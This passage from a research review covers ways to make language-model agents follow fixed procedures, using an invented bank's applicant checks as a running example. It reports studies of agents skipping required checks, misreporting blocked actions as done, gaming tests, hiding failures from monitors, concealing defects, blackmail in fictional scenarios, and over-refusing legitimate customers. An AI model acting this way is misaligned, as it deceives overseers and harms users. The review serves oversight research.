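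The formula requires that either no approval occurs until a search has occurred, or no approval ever occurs. A search for anybody's name would satisfy it, so the bank would also need conditions on the inputs. Xiao and colleagues allow for such conditions. In their refund example, a contract requires an approval before any refund and caps the refund at $42. If the agent has the approval but proposes $50, the software blocks the call before any money moves. A contract can also include an assumption about the agent's environment, such as that the policy service supplies valid authorisations, so that a failure by the service does not count against the agent.

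A procedure written in prose, with or without keywords, is advisory because the model may depart from it. Software can enforce a procedure written in any of the other three forms by executing it.

### Releasing the procedure one step at a time

Schabert and Peters compared an advisory procedure with an enforced one in 15,475 trials, across 13 SOP-Bench domains and four open-weight models. Both arms used the same exact text with keywords. In one arm, the whole text went into the prompt. In the other, a server released each step only after the model had carried out the previous one and reported a result. The server used the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. Each model attempted each case once in each arm. The tools returned prepared results.

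To measure adherence, they compared the set $C$ of tools the model called with the set $N$ of tools expected for the case:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|C\cap N|}{|N|}.$$

A run counted as adherent if its coverage was at least one half. Grounded accuracy is the share of all runs that were both correct and adherent. Path consistency is the share of adherent runs that followed the most common sequence of tools in their domain. One domain branched too widely for the threshold to work, so the results below cover 12 domains. In each pair of figures, the first is for runs given the whole procedure in the prompt and the second is for runs given one step at a time.

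| Model | Adherence | Grounded accuracy | Path consistency | Change in raw accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | 53% → 58% | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | 65% → 78% | −2.5 |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | 70% → 77% | −4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | 74% → 79% | −3.8 |

Adherence rose significantly for every model. Grounded accuracy rose significantly only for Ministral, the smallest, which could carry out single steps but often failed to reconstruct the procedure from a long text. About two-thirds of its gain came from questions it had already answered correctly, but for which it now also followed the steps. The three larger models lost some raw accuracy, and GLM also lost some grounded accuracy.

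The gain in path consistency was significant only for DeepSeek and GLM. On a procedure for classifying dangerous goods, GLM went from six different tool sequences to one. Ministral followed the steps far more often, but used about 50% more different sequences. Each case ran only once, so these figures compare different cases in a domain. They don't measure how much a model varies when it repeats a case, which other studies have examined.

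The effect varied widely between procedures, which the averages do not show. Releasing one step at a time raised grounded accuracy by 40 points in detecting traffic spoofing, where models had mostly not followed the procedure when it was in the prompt. Grounded accuracy fell by 22 points in video classification and by 14 in the harder of two referral-fraud procedures. Schabert and Peters attribute these losses to decision trees in which a model needs to see later steps. The method also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, because the server resent the growing conversation at every step.

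### Correct answers without the checks

The domain closest to the bank's work, "know your business", involves verifying companies. With the procedure in the prompt, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers in this domain came from runs that bypassed the prescribed checks. The share was 48% for Kimi, the strongest of the four models. Schabert and Peters say these runs used none of the verification tools, but their measure establishes only that the runs used fewer than half. When the server released the steps one at a time, the share fell to 8% for Ministral and to zero for the others.

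With the procedure in the prompt, DeepSeek answered 73 of 90 cases correctly, but it skipped the checks in 36 of those 73. When it was given the procedure one step at a time, it answered only 35 cases correctly, but all 35 answers were grounded. A bank that looked only at verdicts would have preferred the first arrangement by a wide margin.

Across all 12 domains, ungrounded correct answers made up 2.1% to 4.5% of prompted runs. But the published counts imply that this one domain accounted for about three-fifths of DeepSeek's ungrounded correct answers and four-fifths of Kimi's. The bank would therefore have misjudged its own risk if it had relied on the average.

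A clearer procedure can be easier to bypass. In a preliminary comparison, Schabert and Peters gave DeepSeek the same procedures in ordinary prose and in the exact version with keywords. Raw accuracy rose from 60.8% with prose to 82.6% with keywords, and grounded accuracy rose from 60.6% to 78.4%, so most of the improvement came from runs that used the tools. But the ungrounded share of correct answers also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%. They attribute this to explicit rules letting the model infer the answer from the application itself. For example, if the bank's prompt says that a registered company with no listed owner gets approval, a model can infer that an ordinary-looking applicant will probably be approved. Adding only a list of tools to the prose had almost no effect on accuracy.

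The study also found a case in which DeepSeek scored higher by bypassing a tool. In a warehouse-inspection domain, which the main study left out, a faulty barcode tool contradicted the answer key in 62 of 150 cases. DeepSeek got 45% right when it followed the steps and used the tool, and 57% right with the procedure in the prompt, because it then read the barcode result from the input data instead. The shortcut looked more competent until someone checked the step-by-step record.

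### What the adherence figures can bear

Requiring only half the expected tools is a lenient standard. In the Larkfield run, the model called two of the bank's three search tools and approved correctly. This study would have counted that approval as grounded, with coverage of two-thirds, even though the sanctions search never ran. The measure is also based only on tool names, so a model could search for the wrong person, run the steps in the wrong order or ignore every result and still count as adherent.

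When Schabert and Peters used a stricter measure of adherence that required every expected tool, releasing single steps lowered adherence for two models instead of raising it, from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. They don't trust this measure either, because SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools each case needs. Single-step release looked worse when they inferred the list from correct prompted runs, and prompting looked worse by a similar margin when they inferred it from correct single-step runs. Ungrounded answers fell under every definition for Ministral, but for the larger models the result depended on the definition.

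The design also explains part of the effect, because a model that receives each instruction only after reporting on the previous one has little opportunity to jump to the verdict. The models still had to carry out the steps and not just report them, and judging by the logs, they usually did.

The experiment also does not isolate the cause. In the single-step arm, the model had shorter instructions, could not see later steps and received some extra guidance at each step, such as treating an empty tool result as a success. Schabert and Peters had also corrected several procedures beforehand using single-step logs from the same tasks. In one customer-service procedure, the model checked whether to escalate a case before checking whether it was resolved. Swapping these checks reduced the accuracy loss under single-step release from 14 points to 4.

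### Letting software choose the branch

The losses on branching procedures might be avoidable if software picked the next step from the results so far. Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Beyond IVR*. They wrote customer-support procedures as graphs, with each node holding a task, its tools and conditions such as "risk level is acceptable". One version of the agent had the whole graph in its prompt as if-then statements. In the other, a state machine gave the model one node at a time and used each tool result to select the next, replacing the instructions and available tools at each step.

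The score is much stricter than a threshold of half the tools. A conversation scores zero if any call is missing, extra or misplaced, and otherwise scores the share of inputs the model filled in correctly. Over 703 simulated conversations, the state machine raised GPT-4o's average from 0.56 to 0.72 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.44 to 0.65, so GPT-4o-mini with the state machine beat GPT-4o without it. Llama 3.3 rose only from 0.25 to 0.33. These models date from 2024, so the scores themselves are out of date, but the comparison still shows where the state machine helped.

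The state machine helped GPT-4o when a tool failed or the customer left out required information. When a tool failed, the model scored 0.51 with the prompt alone and 0.86 with the state machine. When information was missing, it scored 0.31 with the prompt alone and 0.53 with the state machine. When the customer supplied everything and every tool worked, it scored 0.87 either way. With the prompt alone, the agent tended to continue despite the problem. If the bank tested only complete applications with working tools, it would miss most of the difference.

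In both versions, the model would also enter a credit score of 700 when the customer had given 720, because it had picked up the figure from an example in the tool's description. Controlling the order of steps could not prevent this mistake.

### Showing, telling and refusing

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) separates some of the factors that the single-step experiment combined. The agent manages a purchasing project over a 44-turn conversation. The user asks for steps out of order, cancels one midway, and sometimes brings up a finished step with a new work-order number. The agent must carry out each step once, when its prerequisites are complete, and repeat it only on an explicit order.

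All the agents got the same project plan. In the weakest arrangement, they had only the plan and the conversation. In the second, they also saw an accurate checklist of what was finished, blocked or cancelled. In the third, software worked out what the checklist implied for the current request and gave the agent a direct instruction, such as "already done". In the fourth, a gate also blocked any action that the project's state did not allow. Each figure below is the share of 128 ten-step projects that the agent completed without error.

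| | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| Accurate checklist | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| Direct instruction | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Gate | 98% | 98% | 95% |

Without reasoning, models often repeated a finished step even when the checklist marked it as done. Qwen3-235B did better with an unverified checklist that it kept itself (70%) than with the accurate one (55%). Direct instructions worked to the extent that models followed them. In larger projects, the smaller Qwen model followed 85% of the warnings, the larger one 95% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 100%.

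With reasoning on, no two neighbouring rows in the last column differ significantly. But on larger projects with more dependencies, the same model went from 63% with the conversation alone to 88% with a checklist and 93% with the gate. For Qwen3-235B, the gate's advantage over direct instructions is no longer significant if a reply that quotes a step's code while declining the request does not count as carrying out the step.

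Adding one sentence to the instructions could matter as much as any of this machinery. An earlier version of the project plan omitted the instruction to do each step once. On the same 32 projects, using only the conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning completed 16 without that sentence and all 32 with it. Without reasoning, adding the sentence raised the number completed from 4 to 11. A capable reasoning model may therefore need a complete procedure more than a gate, at least on projects of this kind.

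A gate also depends on accurate information. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the record of finished steps and prerequisites, success fell from 98% to 72% with an average of 0.8 errors per project, and to 41% with 1.9. Rewording the user's requests led the software to match about 2.4% of them to the wrong step or to none, and success with the gate fell from 100% to 78%. Success with direct instructions fell further, from 92% to 58%, because models that followed instructions also followed mistaken ones.

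A gate built from the airline's policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54% on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. It made no difference to the smaller Qwen model, which rarely attempted actions the policy forbade. The bank can estimate the benefit of a gate in advance by counting how often its model attempts a forbidden action.

### Contracts that refuse a call

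The state machine leads the agent along a path. Xiao and colleagues instead let the agent choose its own path, but they refuse calls that break a contract. Each refusal includes a short explanation, such as an instruction to check the policy first, and the agent can try again. They tested this on SOPBench with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 40 tasks in each of seven domains.

With no procedure, the agent completed 91% of the requests the rules permitted but withheld the action on only 32% of those they forbade. With the procedure in the prompt, it withheld the action on 94% of forbidden requests but completed only 64% of permitted ones, because it refused many legitimate customers. A second language model that judged each call blocked 98% of forbidden requests but let through only 24% of permitted ones. The contracts achieved 90% and 98%.

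The gap between prompting and contracts widened as procedures included more constraints. On permitted requests, the prompted agent succeeded 87% of the time with one or two constraints but only 18% with ten or more. Success with contracts never fell below 77%. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker Gemini model, the prompted agent's success at withholding forbidden actions fell from 94% to 45%, while success with contracts stayed at 98%. Even with contracts, completion of permitted requests fell from 90% to 68%, because a contract does not make the model more capable.

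The system succeeded partly because the researchers compiled its contracts from the same published rules that the benchmark uses to decide which requests are forbidden. A bank has no such ready-made rules, and the gate would enforce any error made in translating the bank's procedure. Even with the benchmark's rules to work from, the contracts flagged only about 75% of 5,435 recorded runs in which various models had taken a forbidden action. The researchers attributed the misses to gaps in what the contracts covered. Two of the three authors also work at Sponsio Labs, whose software the system grew out of.

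Contracts can also be used to check a finished log, as Xiao and colleagues did with 37 rules on τ²-bench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 60%, 36% and 25% of tasks in the three domains, but there was no task on which it did so without breaking a rule in at least one attempt. Most of this gap came from one rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, all four attempts were correct and compliant on 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks. More worryingly, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of its successful runs on telecoms tasks. The bank should therefore see violations broken down by rule, since a total would give a breach of etiquette the same weight as a missing sanctions search.

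### What a gate leaves to the model

If every approval has to pass through the bank's gate, and the gate's record is right, the model cannot approve Larkfield before a sanctions search has run. This guarantee covers the order of actions and holds for any model. Zhang and colleagues calculated that, with the gate in place, a program that has no memory and tries to carry out every request would complete 99% of their projects. High compliance in such a system is therefore a reason to trust the gate but no evidence that the model understands the procedure.

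The gate can refuse a premature approval but cannot make the model go back and search. In SOPBench's healthcare domain, the agent sometimes gave up after a refusal whose cause it could have fixed. If that happened at the bank, Larkfield's application would sit undecided until someone noticed. The model may also misreport the outcome. In one set of Zhang and colleagues' runs, the gate refused 86 actions, and in 70 of those cases the agent's reply read as though the work had been done. A bank that read the model's messages but not the gate's log could believe it had opened accounts that don't exist. Notifying the agent of the refusal within the same turn eliminated these misleading replies.

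Within a step, the model still has to choose inputs, read results and weigh them. Even in Schabert and Peters's single-step arm, 15% to 29% of adherent runs ended in a wrong answer. The bank can use the gate to check some of this work. It can require a search for every name the ownership query returned, which would catch a misspelling, and it can block approval whenever a search returns an exact match.

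A search for an owner called Susan Clark might return only a near match, such as a listed Susan Clarke with a birth date one year off. A rule that blocks every near match would stop many innocent applicants. If another model decides which matches count, the gate will enforce that model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen on PM-Bench, a test of whether an agent recognises from free text that a planned task has come due. The smaller Qwen model scored 63% with only the conversation, 72% with a record of its outstanding tasks, and 55% with a gate that enforced a separate judgement of what was due. The gate refused about 22 choices in each run, and 17 of them were correct.

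## Experiments on training models to reason by a set procedure

A gate can block an approval until the sanctions search has run, but it can't improve the model's judgement of a near match. To improve that judgement, an organisation can try to train the model to follow the procedure, which may also avoid the need to include the procedure's full text in every prompt. The four main training methods differ in the data they need and what they reward.

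Pellgate Joinery, the invented applicant with a part-owner on a sanctions list, can serve as a training case for all of them. In a run that follows the bank's procedure, the model queries the company register and finds that the company is active. It then finds two owners in the ownership records, Susan Clarke and David Marsh. It searches the sanctions lists for both, finds a match for Clarke and declines the application.

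### Fine-tuning on worked examples

This method treats the whole Pellgate run as one example, including the application, the tool calls and their results, the reasoning between calls and the verdict. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

$$-\sum_{t\in M}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

where $M$ is the set of tokens that the model should write itself. Tool results stay out of $M$, because training on them would teach the model to make up search results. The formula gives every token in $M$ the same weight. A request to search for Susan Clarke might take 20 tokens in a run of 600, so a model could learn to write a convincing case file and still be unreliable about the search.

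Generating several hundred of these runs with a model is cheaper than having staff write them by hand. The bank puts the full procedure in a prompt, has a model work through past applications and keeps the runs whose logs show every step. It then deletes the procedure from the prompts and trains the model on what is left. This method, which researchers call context distillation, teaches the model to follow the procedure when the prompt contains only the application.

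Fine-tuning may leave much of how the original model works unchanged. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, built a classifier that uses features of two models' written reasoning to predict which model wrote a text. It was right 80–100% of the time when the models differed substantially in size, base model or speciality. It did worse when the two models came from the same base, which suggests that they still reasoned in similar ways despite their different training.

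### Process supervision

Process supervision scores each step separately. In the Larkfield run that skipped the sanctions search, the register and ownership queries would get full marks, but the statement "no sanctions concerns" would get none, even though the approval was right.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps for correctness in model-written solutions to competition maths problems. They trained a second model to predict the labels and used it to choose among many attempts at each problem. This model chose a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for a model trained only on whether final answers were right. The researchers did not use the step labels to train the model that wrote the solutions.

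Developers have since relied heavily on rewards for final answers. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from 2025, was trained largely this way. Some researchers now deliberately leave the reasoning text ungraded. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) did so when they trained a model on a set of written rules, and they describe this as recommended practice.

Marking each step still suits the bank, because most of its steps are tool calls, which its own program can mark from the log without reading the reasoning. Steps that exist only as text are harder to mark, and researchers have built separate benchmarks to test the graders that try to mark them.

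### Deliberative alignment

Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in 2024 to train models to apply safety policies. It begins like context distillation. A model answers questions with the policy in its prompt and reasons about which parts apply. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out poor responses. The trainers then delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the relevant passage unaided. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, a judge model with access to the policy scores the answers but doesn't see the reasoning.

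For Pellgate, the target reasoning might read: "The procedure requires a search for every owner. Clarke owns half the company. An exact match means I must decline." A model that can recall the rule may also be able to apply it to cases missing from the examples, such as an owner whose surname is one letter away from a listed name, but the bank must retrain the model whenever the rule changes.

Khursheed and colleagues tested a version of this method on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. Their "constitution" contained five rules: avoid serious harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses. The last two help measure the effect of training because the original model didn't have those preferences. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents describing the rules in various settings. They then trained it on filtered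 answers it had generated with the constitution in its instructions. Finally, they ran 60 steps of reinforcement learning against a judge that compared the model's answers with the constitution.

Khursheed and colleagues trained models on three versions of the constitution, which gave different reasons for the same rules. The trained models almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company. One version presented the rules as binding because the constitution assigned them, and the model trained on it cited the constitution when asked to explain a choice. Another version derived everything from American interests, and the model trained on it cited benefits to America. The two models made nearly the same choices, but each gave the reason in its training text. If the bank's model cites the procedure after every decision, that likewise shows that it has learned to cite the procedure.

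The results were mixed for more important behaviour. The trained models gamed the grading less often on short written tasks, but about as often as before on coding tasks with contradictory tests. In a simulated workplace test, two of the three trained versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the untrained model.

### Reinforcement fine-tuning against a rubric

A rubric divides the score among several requirements. The bank might use

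$$r=0.4\,v+0.2\,q+0.4\,s,$$

where $v$ is 1 for a correct verdict, $q$ is 1 if both the register and ownership queries ran, and $s$ is the share of owners the model searched for before deciding. The data are applications with known verdicts, plus a program that reads the log. Nobody has to write a model run.

One common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, subtracts the average score of the runs on an application from each run's score and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes runs with a positive result more likely and runs with a negative result less likely. Suppose the model produces four runs on Larkfield, all ending in a correct approval:

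| Run | Sanctions search | Verdict-only score | Adjustment | Rubric score | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both owners | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | +1 |
| 2 | Both owners | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | +1 |
| 3 | None | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | −1 |
| 4 | None | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | −1 |

A grader that marks only the verdict can't discourage skipping the search on Larkfield, but it could on Pellgate, where a run without a search would probably end in a wrong approval. A bank that can grade only verdicts should therefore include many more listed owners in its training cases than it meets in practice, with enough ordinary applicants that declining everybody doesn't score well.

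The rubric gives the software nothing to reinforce at the start of training if the model never searches without being told to, because all four runs then score 0.6. Trainers can avoid this by fine-tuning on worked examples first, the order Khursheed and colleagues used. The rubric also gives marks for the search even if the model ignores the result, but in cases like Pellgate a model that does so loses the marks for the verdict.

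### Whether models obey instructions about their own reasoning

The bank could also try to control the reasoning text directly, for example by telling the model to write it as a numbered list with one entry per check. Models are poor at following such instructions. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) paired 300 maths, science and common-sense questions with instructions that a program could check. The instructions specified the language, set a word limit, or required a closing disclaimer, JSON format, capital letters or no commas. Six open-weight models received each instruction twice, once for the reasoning and once for the final response.

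On average, 15.6% of reasoning traces complied with the instructions, against 57.3% of responses. Qwen3-235B complied in 78.7% of its responses, the highest rate of any model, but in only 25% of its reasoning traces. No model ever reasoned in JSON or in capitals, although GPT-OSS-120B produced JSON in 75% of responses when told to. Models complied more often when told which language to reason in, and DeepSeek-R1 always did. Kwon and colleagues set the word limit tight enough that a model that ignored it would comply only about 20% of the time. Compliance was also higher on question sets that models answered more accurately, so the bank might see the least compliance on its hardest applications.

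Fine-tuning helped a little. Kwon and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on synthetic examples of compliant reasoning, and the share of its reasoning traces that followed the instruction rose from 0.11 to 0.27.

All six types of instruction concern format, language or length, not how to solve the problem, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model can follow the bank's checks in order. A model that can't reason in capitals might still trace every owner correctly.

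Instructions about method worked better in Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues' *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (2025). The researchers told two small models to use one of four strategies on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In "supposition following", for example, the solver assumes that someone is a knight, traces the consequences and tries the alternative if they contradict each other. In "chain construction", the solver links the statements into a series of implications. The researchers then labelled 100 answers by hand for each prompt. Each pair of figures below gives the share of answers that used the strategy, first without instructions and then with them.

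| Strategy | Phi-4 | R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|
| Supposition following | 88% → 99% | 64% → 81% |
| Chain construction | 12% → 61% | 11% → 53% |
| Compound | 12% → 81% | 34% → 78% |
| Concatenation | 17% → 55% | 2% → 32% |

A prompt can make a model use a method it seldom uses much more often, but not reliably enough for a mandatory check. In preliminary trials, a definition of the strategy followed by abstract steps worked better than a definition alone or a template to fill in. The labels describe what the models wrote, but the models might have reached their answers some other way.

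Naming a strategy in the prompt hardly changed accuracy. R1-Distill solved between 61% and 63% of the puzzles under all five prompts, including the one that named no strategy. It solved 90% of the puzzles under at least one of the four strategies. That figure exaggerates the value of choosing the right strategy, because four attempts at a puzzle are more likely to produce a right answer than one, even without a change of strategy.

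Newer models may follow such instructions more closely than the 2025 models did. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google DeepMind's newest models, generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to.

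### Why safety researchers prefer reasoning that is hard to control

Kwon and colleagues regard low compliance as a defect. If a model reasoned in JSON or cited evidence for each step, a program could check every trace, and the bank's auditors would have much less to read. They also argue that a model has less room for hidden shortcuts when its reasoning follows instructions.

Many safety researchers find the same low scores reassuring. They want to read a model's reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave, which works only while the model can't easily leave those signs out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations, says this kind of monitoring may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI now tests for controllability as a risk. The monitorability chapter of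 its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists it under "adversarial conditions", alongside tests of whether the model can evade a monitor.

Rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks can make the reasoning stop reflecting what the model does. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) found that, under such a reward, a model came to write reasonable-looking reasoning alongside code that exploited its tests.

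The bank can avoid most of this conflict by scoring the model's tool calls, their inputs and the verdict, but not its reasoning. If it wants a numbered list of checks, it can ask for one in the final response, where models comply far more often. For a judgement that involves no search, such as whether an ownership structure is suspicious, it can require the model to submit a short form through a tool before deciding, so that the form is part of the action record. The form is the model's own account and may be inaccurate, but the bank hasn't trained the private reasoning to agree with it, so a reviewer can compare the two.

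This only helps if the bank can see the reasoning and the model writes down what matters. Both OpenAI and Anthropic report that their newest models can do more reasoning without writing it out. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites this as a reason for Anthropic to develop ways to monitor models' internal computation.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts what the model will do

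Two methods from 2026 reward written reasoning that helps the same model or another one predict behaviour. Neither requires a particular format or procedure.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, add a cue to a two-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and run the model with and without it. A second model, the simulator, is given the version with the cue, along with the first model's reasoning and answer, and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. If it is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning, usually to state that the cue influenced the answer, with up to ten attempts to get a correct prediction from the simulator. They then train the model to make the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones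 less likely.

Always confessing to the cue's influence would not pay, because the training also penalises false admissions. The main score combines both requirements:

$$\text{G-mean}=\sqrt{\text{recall}\times(1-\text{false-positive rate})}.$$

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator identifies. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training GPT-OSS-120B raised recall from 12% to 87% and kept false positives below 3%. G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. Asking for faithful reasoning helped much less. Even with a prompt that described the test in detail, Qwen3-235B scored 25 points below the trained version.

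In one example, a woman who has eaten her husband's last doughnut asks whether this was morally unacceptable and adds that she thinks not. Before training, the model called this a minor matter and answered "no". After training, it first reasoned that eating the doughnut was unacceptable. It then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and again answered "no", so the training had made it admit that it was deferring to her but had not made it less deferential.

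A bank model trained this way might openly write "both names look ordinary, so I will approve without searching". That would be very useful to an auditor, but the bank would still need another way to make the model search.

The admissions carried over to other datasets and to cues not seen in training, but not to every kind of influence. When cues argued against an answer instead of for one, G-mean for Qwen3-235B rose only from 53% to 57%. Hase and Potts also tried more general changes, such as asking the same question about a different substance. Training on these improved the simulator's accuracy by about two points, and on two of the four datasets the gain came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning. Training on either cues or general changes didn't help with the other. The bank would have to train on the influences it worries about, including ones that count against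 an applicant, such as an address in a poor area.

Rewriting reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning alone took more than ten. It also did better on new cues, at 81% against about 67%. Reinforcement learning lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left the length almost unchanged. Accuracy on the questions themselves usually changed by only one or two points.

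Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, need no cues or simulator. Their method samples $n$ runs on a prompt $x$, each with reasoning $z_i$ and output $o_i$. The reward for a run is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log p(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}p(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right],$$

where $|o_i|$ is the output's length in tokens. Reasoning earns a high reward if it makes its own output much more likely than the other runs' reasoning would.

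Suppose the verdict is a single token and one of four runs on Pellgate finds the match and declines. That run's reasoning gives "decline" a probability of 90%, while the reasoning from each of the other runs gives it 10%. The average is 30%, so the reward is $\ln(0.9/0.3)\approx1.1$. On Larkfield, almost any reasoning leads to approval, so every run earns close to zero and the verdict provides little training signal. The reward also doesn't measure whether the reasoning follows the bank's rules. "The names look ordinary, so approve" may predict the verdict as well as a report of a completed search does.

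Anwar and colleagues add two safeguards. The training concentrates on the least informative reasoning, so that a few very clear traces can't produce a good average. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, which discourages it from developing a private code.

They tried the method on three models with damaged reasoning. The first was GPT-OSS-120B, which they had trained to reason briefly. On difficult science questions, a judge's average score for the completeness and readability of its reasoning had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42% of the loss on general-knowledge questions and 24% on competition maths. These figures are well below the recovery of "most or all" of the lost monitorability claimed in the paper's summary for the three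 models.

The second was a customer-service model that had learned to conceal product defects. It denied a known defect in 56% of relevant cases before the new training and 25% after it. A monitor caught 93% of the remaining denials, up from 40%. Before it learned to conceal defects, the model had denied them less than 1% of the time. The third, a small coding model, had learned to hide failed solutions from a monitor. The new training raised the share of failures that the monitor caught from 1% to 37%. Rewarding longer reasoning raised that share only to 4%, so length explains little of the improvement.

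The training changed behaviour as well as reasoning, because it can make a model more likely to use a different strategy instead of revealing its old one. The coding model's rate of genuinely correct solutions rose from 11% to 49%. Such a change could also make results worse, so a bank that used this method would have to recheck the model's verdicts after training.

The method also made undamaged models easier to monitor. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a monitor read part of a model's reasoning and predicted whether the answer would be safe. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose from 64% to 75%, even though the reasoning had become shorter. But the reasoning did not always become more faithful. Anwar and colleagues cut it short to see how much the output changed, and found that it had gained influence over the output in the customer-service and coding models,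 but not on the safety benchmarks.

### Whether the training carries over to new cases

The bank can test a trained model on applications like those in its training data, but it also wants the model to follow the procedure for applicants that nobody anticipated. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem at Anthropic. Their test put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The model took such actions in 22% of cases on average.

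The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced misconduct only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an instruction to think carefully about ethics and rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in these transcripts too, but more often explained the values behind its choice. Training on them cut misconduct to 3%, and training on nearly three times as much data cut it to about 1%.

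In a quite different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant never has to choose its own action. Training on 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and the resulting model did better on a separate, broader audit of its conduct. The quality of the responses mattered a great deal. Misconduct rose to 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each response after comparing it with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution.

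For the bank, this suggests using worked examples that explain why the search matters, for instance that an ordinary name is no evidence that an applicant is off the list. It also suggests varying the cases widely, perhaps including some where a junior employee asks the model for advice about an application. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments measured misconduct rather than adherence to a list of checks. The models also had their private reasoning turned off, so "reasoning" here means the explanation in the response. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

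Their results also show how a narrow test can mislead. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the test, the model's blackmail rate fell nearly to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. If the bank trains its model on companies with two owners and tests it on other companies with two owners, it will learn little about how the model handles a trust. Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

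Explaining the rules didn't help in every experiment. Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between models trained on rules alone and models whose constitution gave reasons for them. However, their model was much smaller, and the constitution's reasons were odd, justifying even honesty by American interests. They also asked whether the training would survive later rewards for breaking the rules.

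Training models on a constitution delayed the effect of later harmful training but mostly didn't prevent it. In one experiment, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for answering harmful requests that the researchers had rewritten as maths problems. The share of these requests that the original gpt-oss-20b answered harmfully rose from 8% to 82% after 60 training steps. The models trained on a constitution reached 60% at that point and had caught up by step 120. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution on other prompts limited the share to 65%. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm took about as long to change as the others, so the rule can't explain the delay.

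The constitution had a clearer effect on what the models wrote. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, such as that a shiv is "just a small weapon". After the same training, the original model gave such an argument in 34% of its harmful answers, and it often treated the request as an ordinary calculation. In a second experiment, which rewarded cheating on coding tasks, monitors caught fewer cheats by the constitution-trained models than by the original model.

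A bank could create the same conflict by accident. Suppose it trains a model on its procedure, then runs a second round of training that rewards fast approvals with few tool calls. The model may learn to skip the search and to write that the sanctions rule doesn't cover a small local joinery. An auditor would find the rule cited in the reasoning and might take that as a sign that the model followed it.

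Narrow fine-tuning without reasoning carries a related risk. Chua and colleagues (2025), cited by Khursheed and colleagues, fine-tuned models on malicious examples that contained no reasoning. When they turned reasoning back on, the models rationalised their misconduct. The bank's examples would be benign, so the parallel is uncertain, but if a bank tuned a model on verdicts alone and later turned its reasoning on, the reasoning text might not explain the verdicts.

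Putting the procedure back into the prompt may not repair the damage either. Khursheed and colleagues included the constitution in their retrained models' instructions and, in another test, started the models' reasoning with a reminder of it. Neither brought the rate of harmful answers close to its original level.

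## Repeated-run studies of answers and of the steps taken

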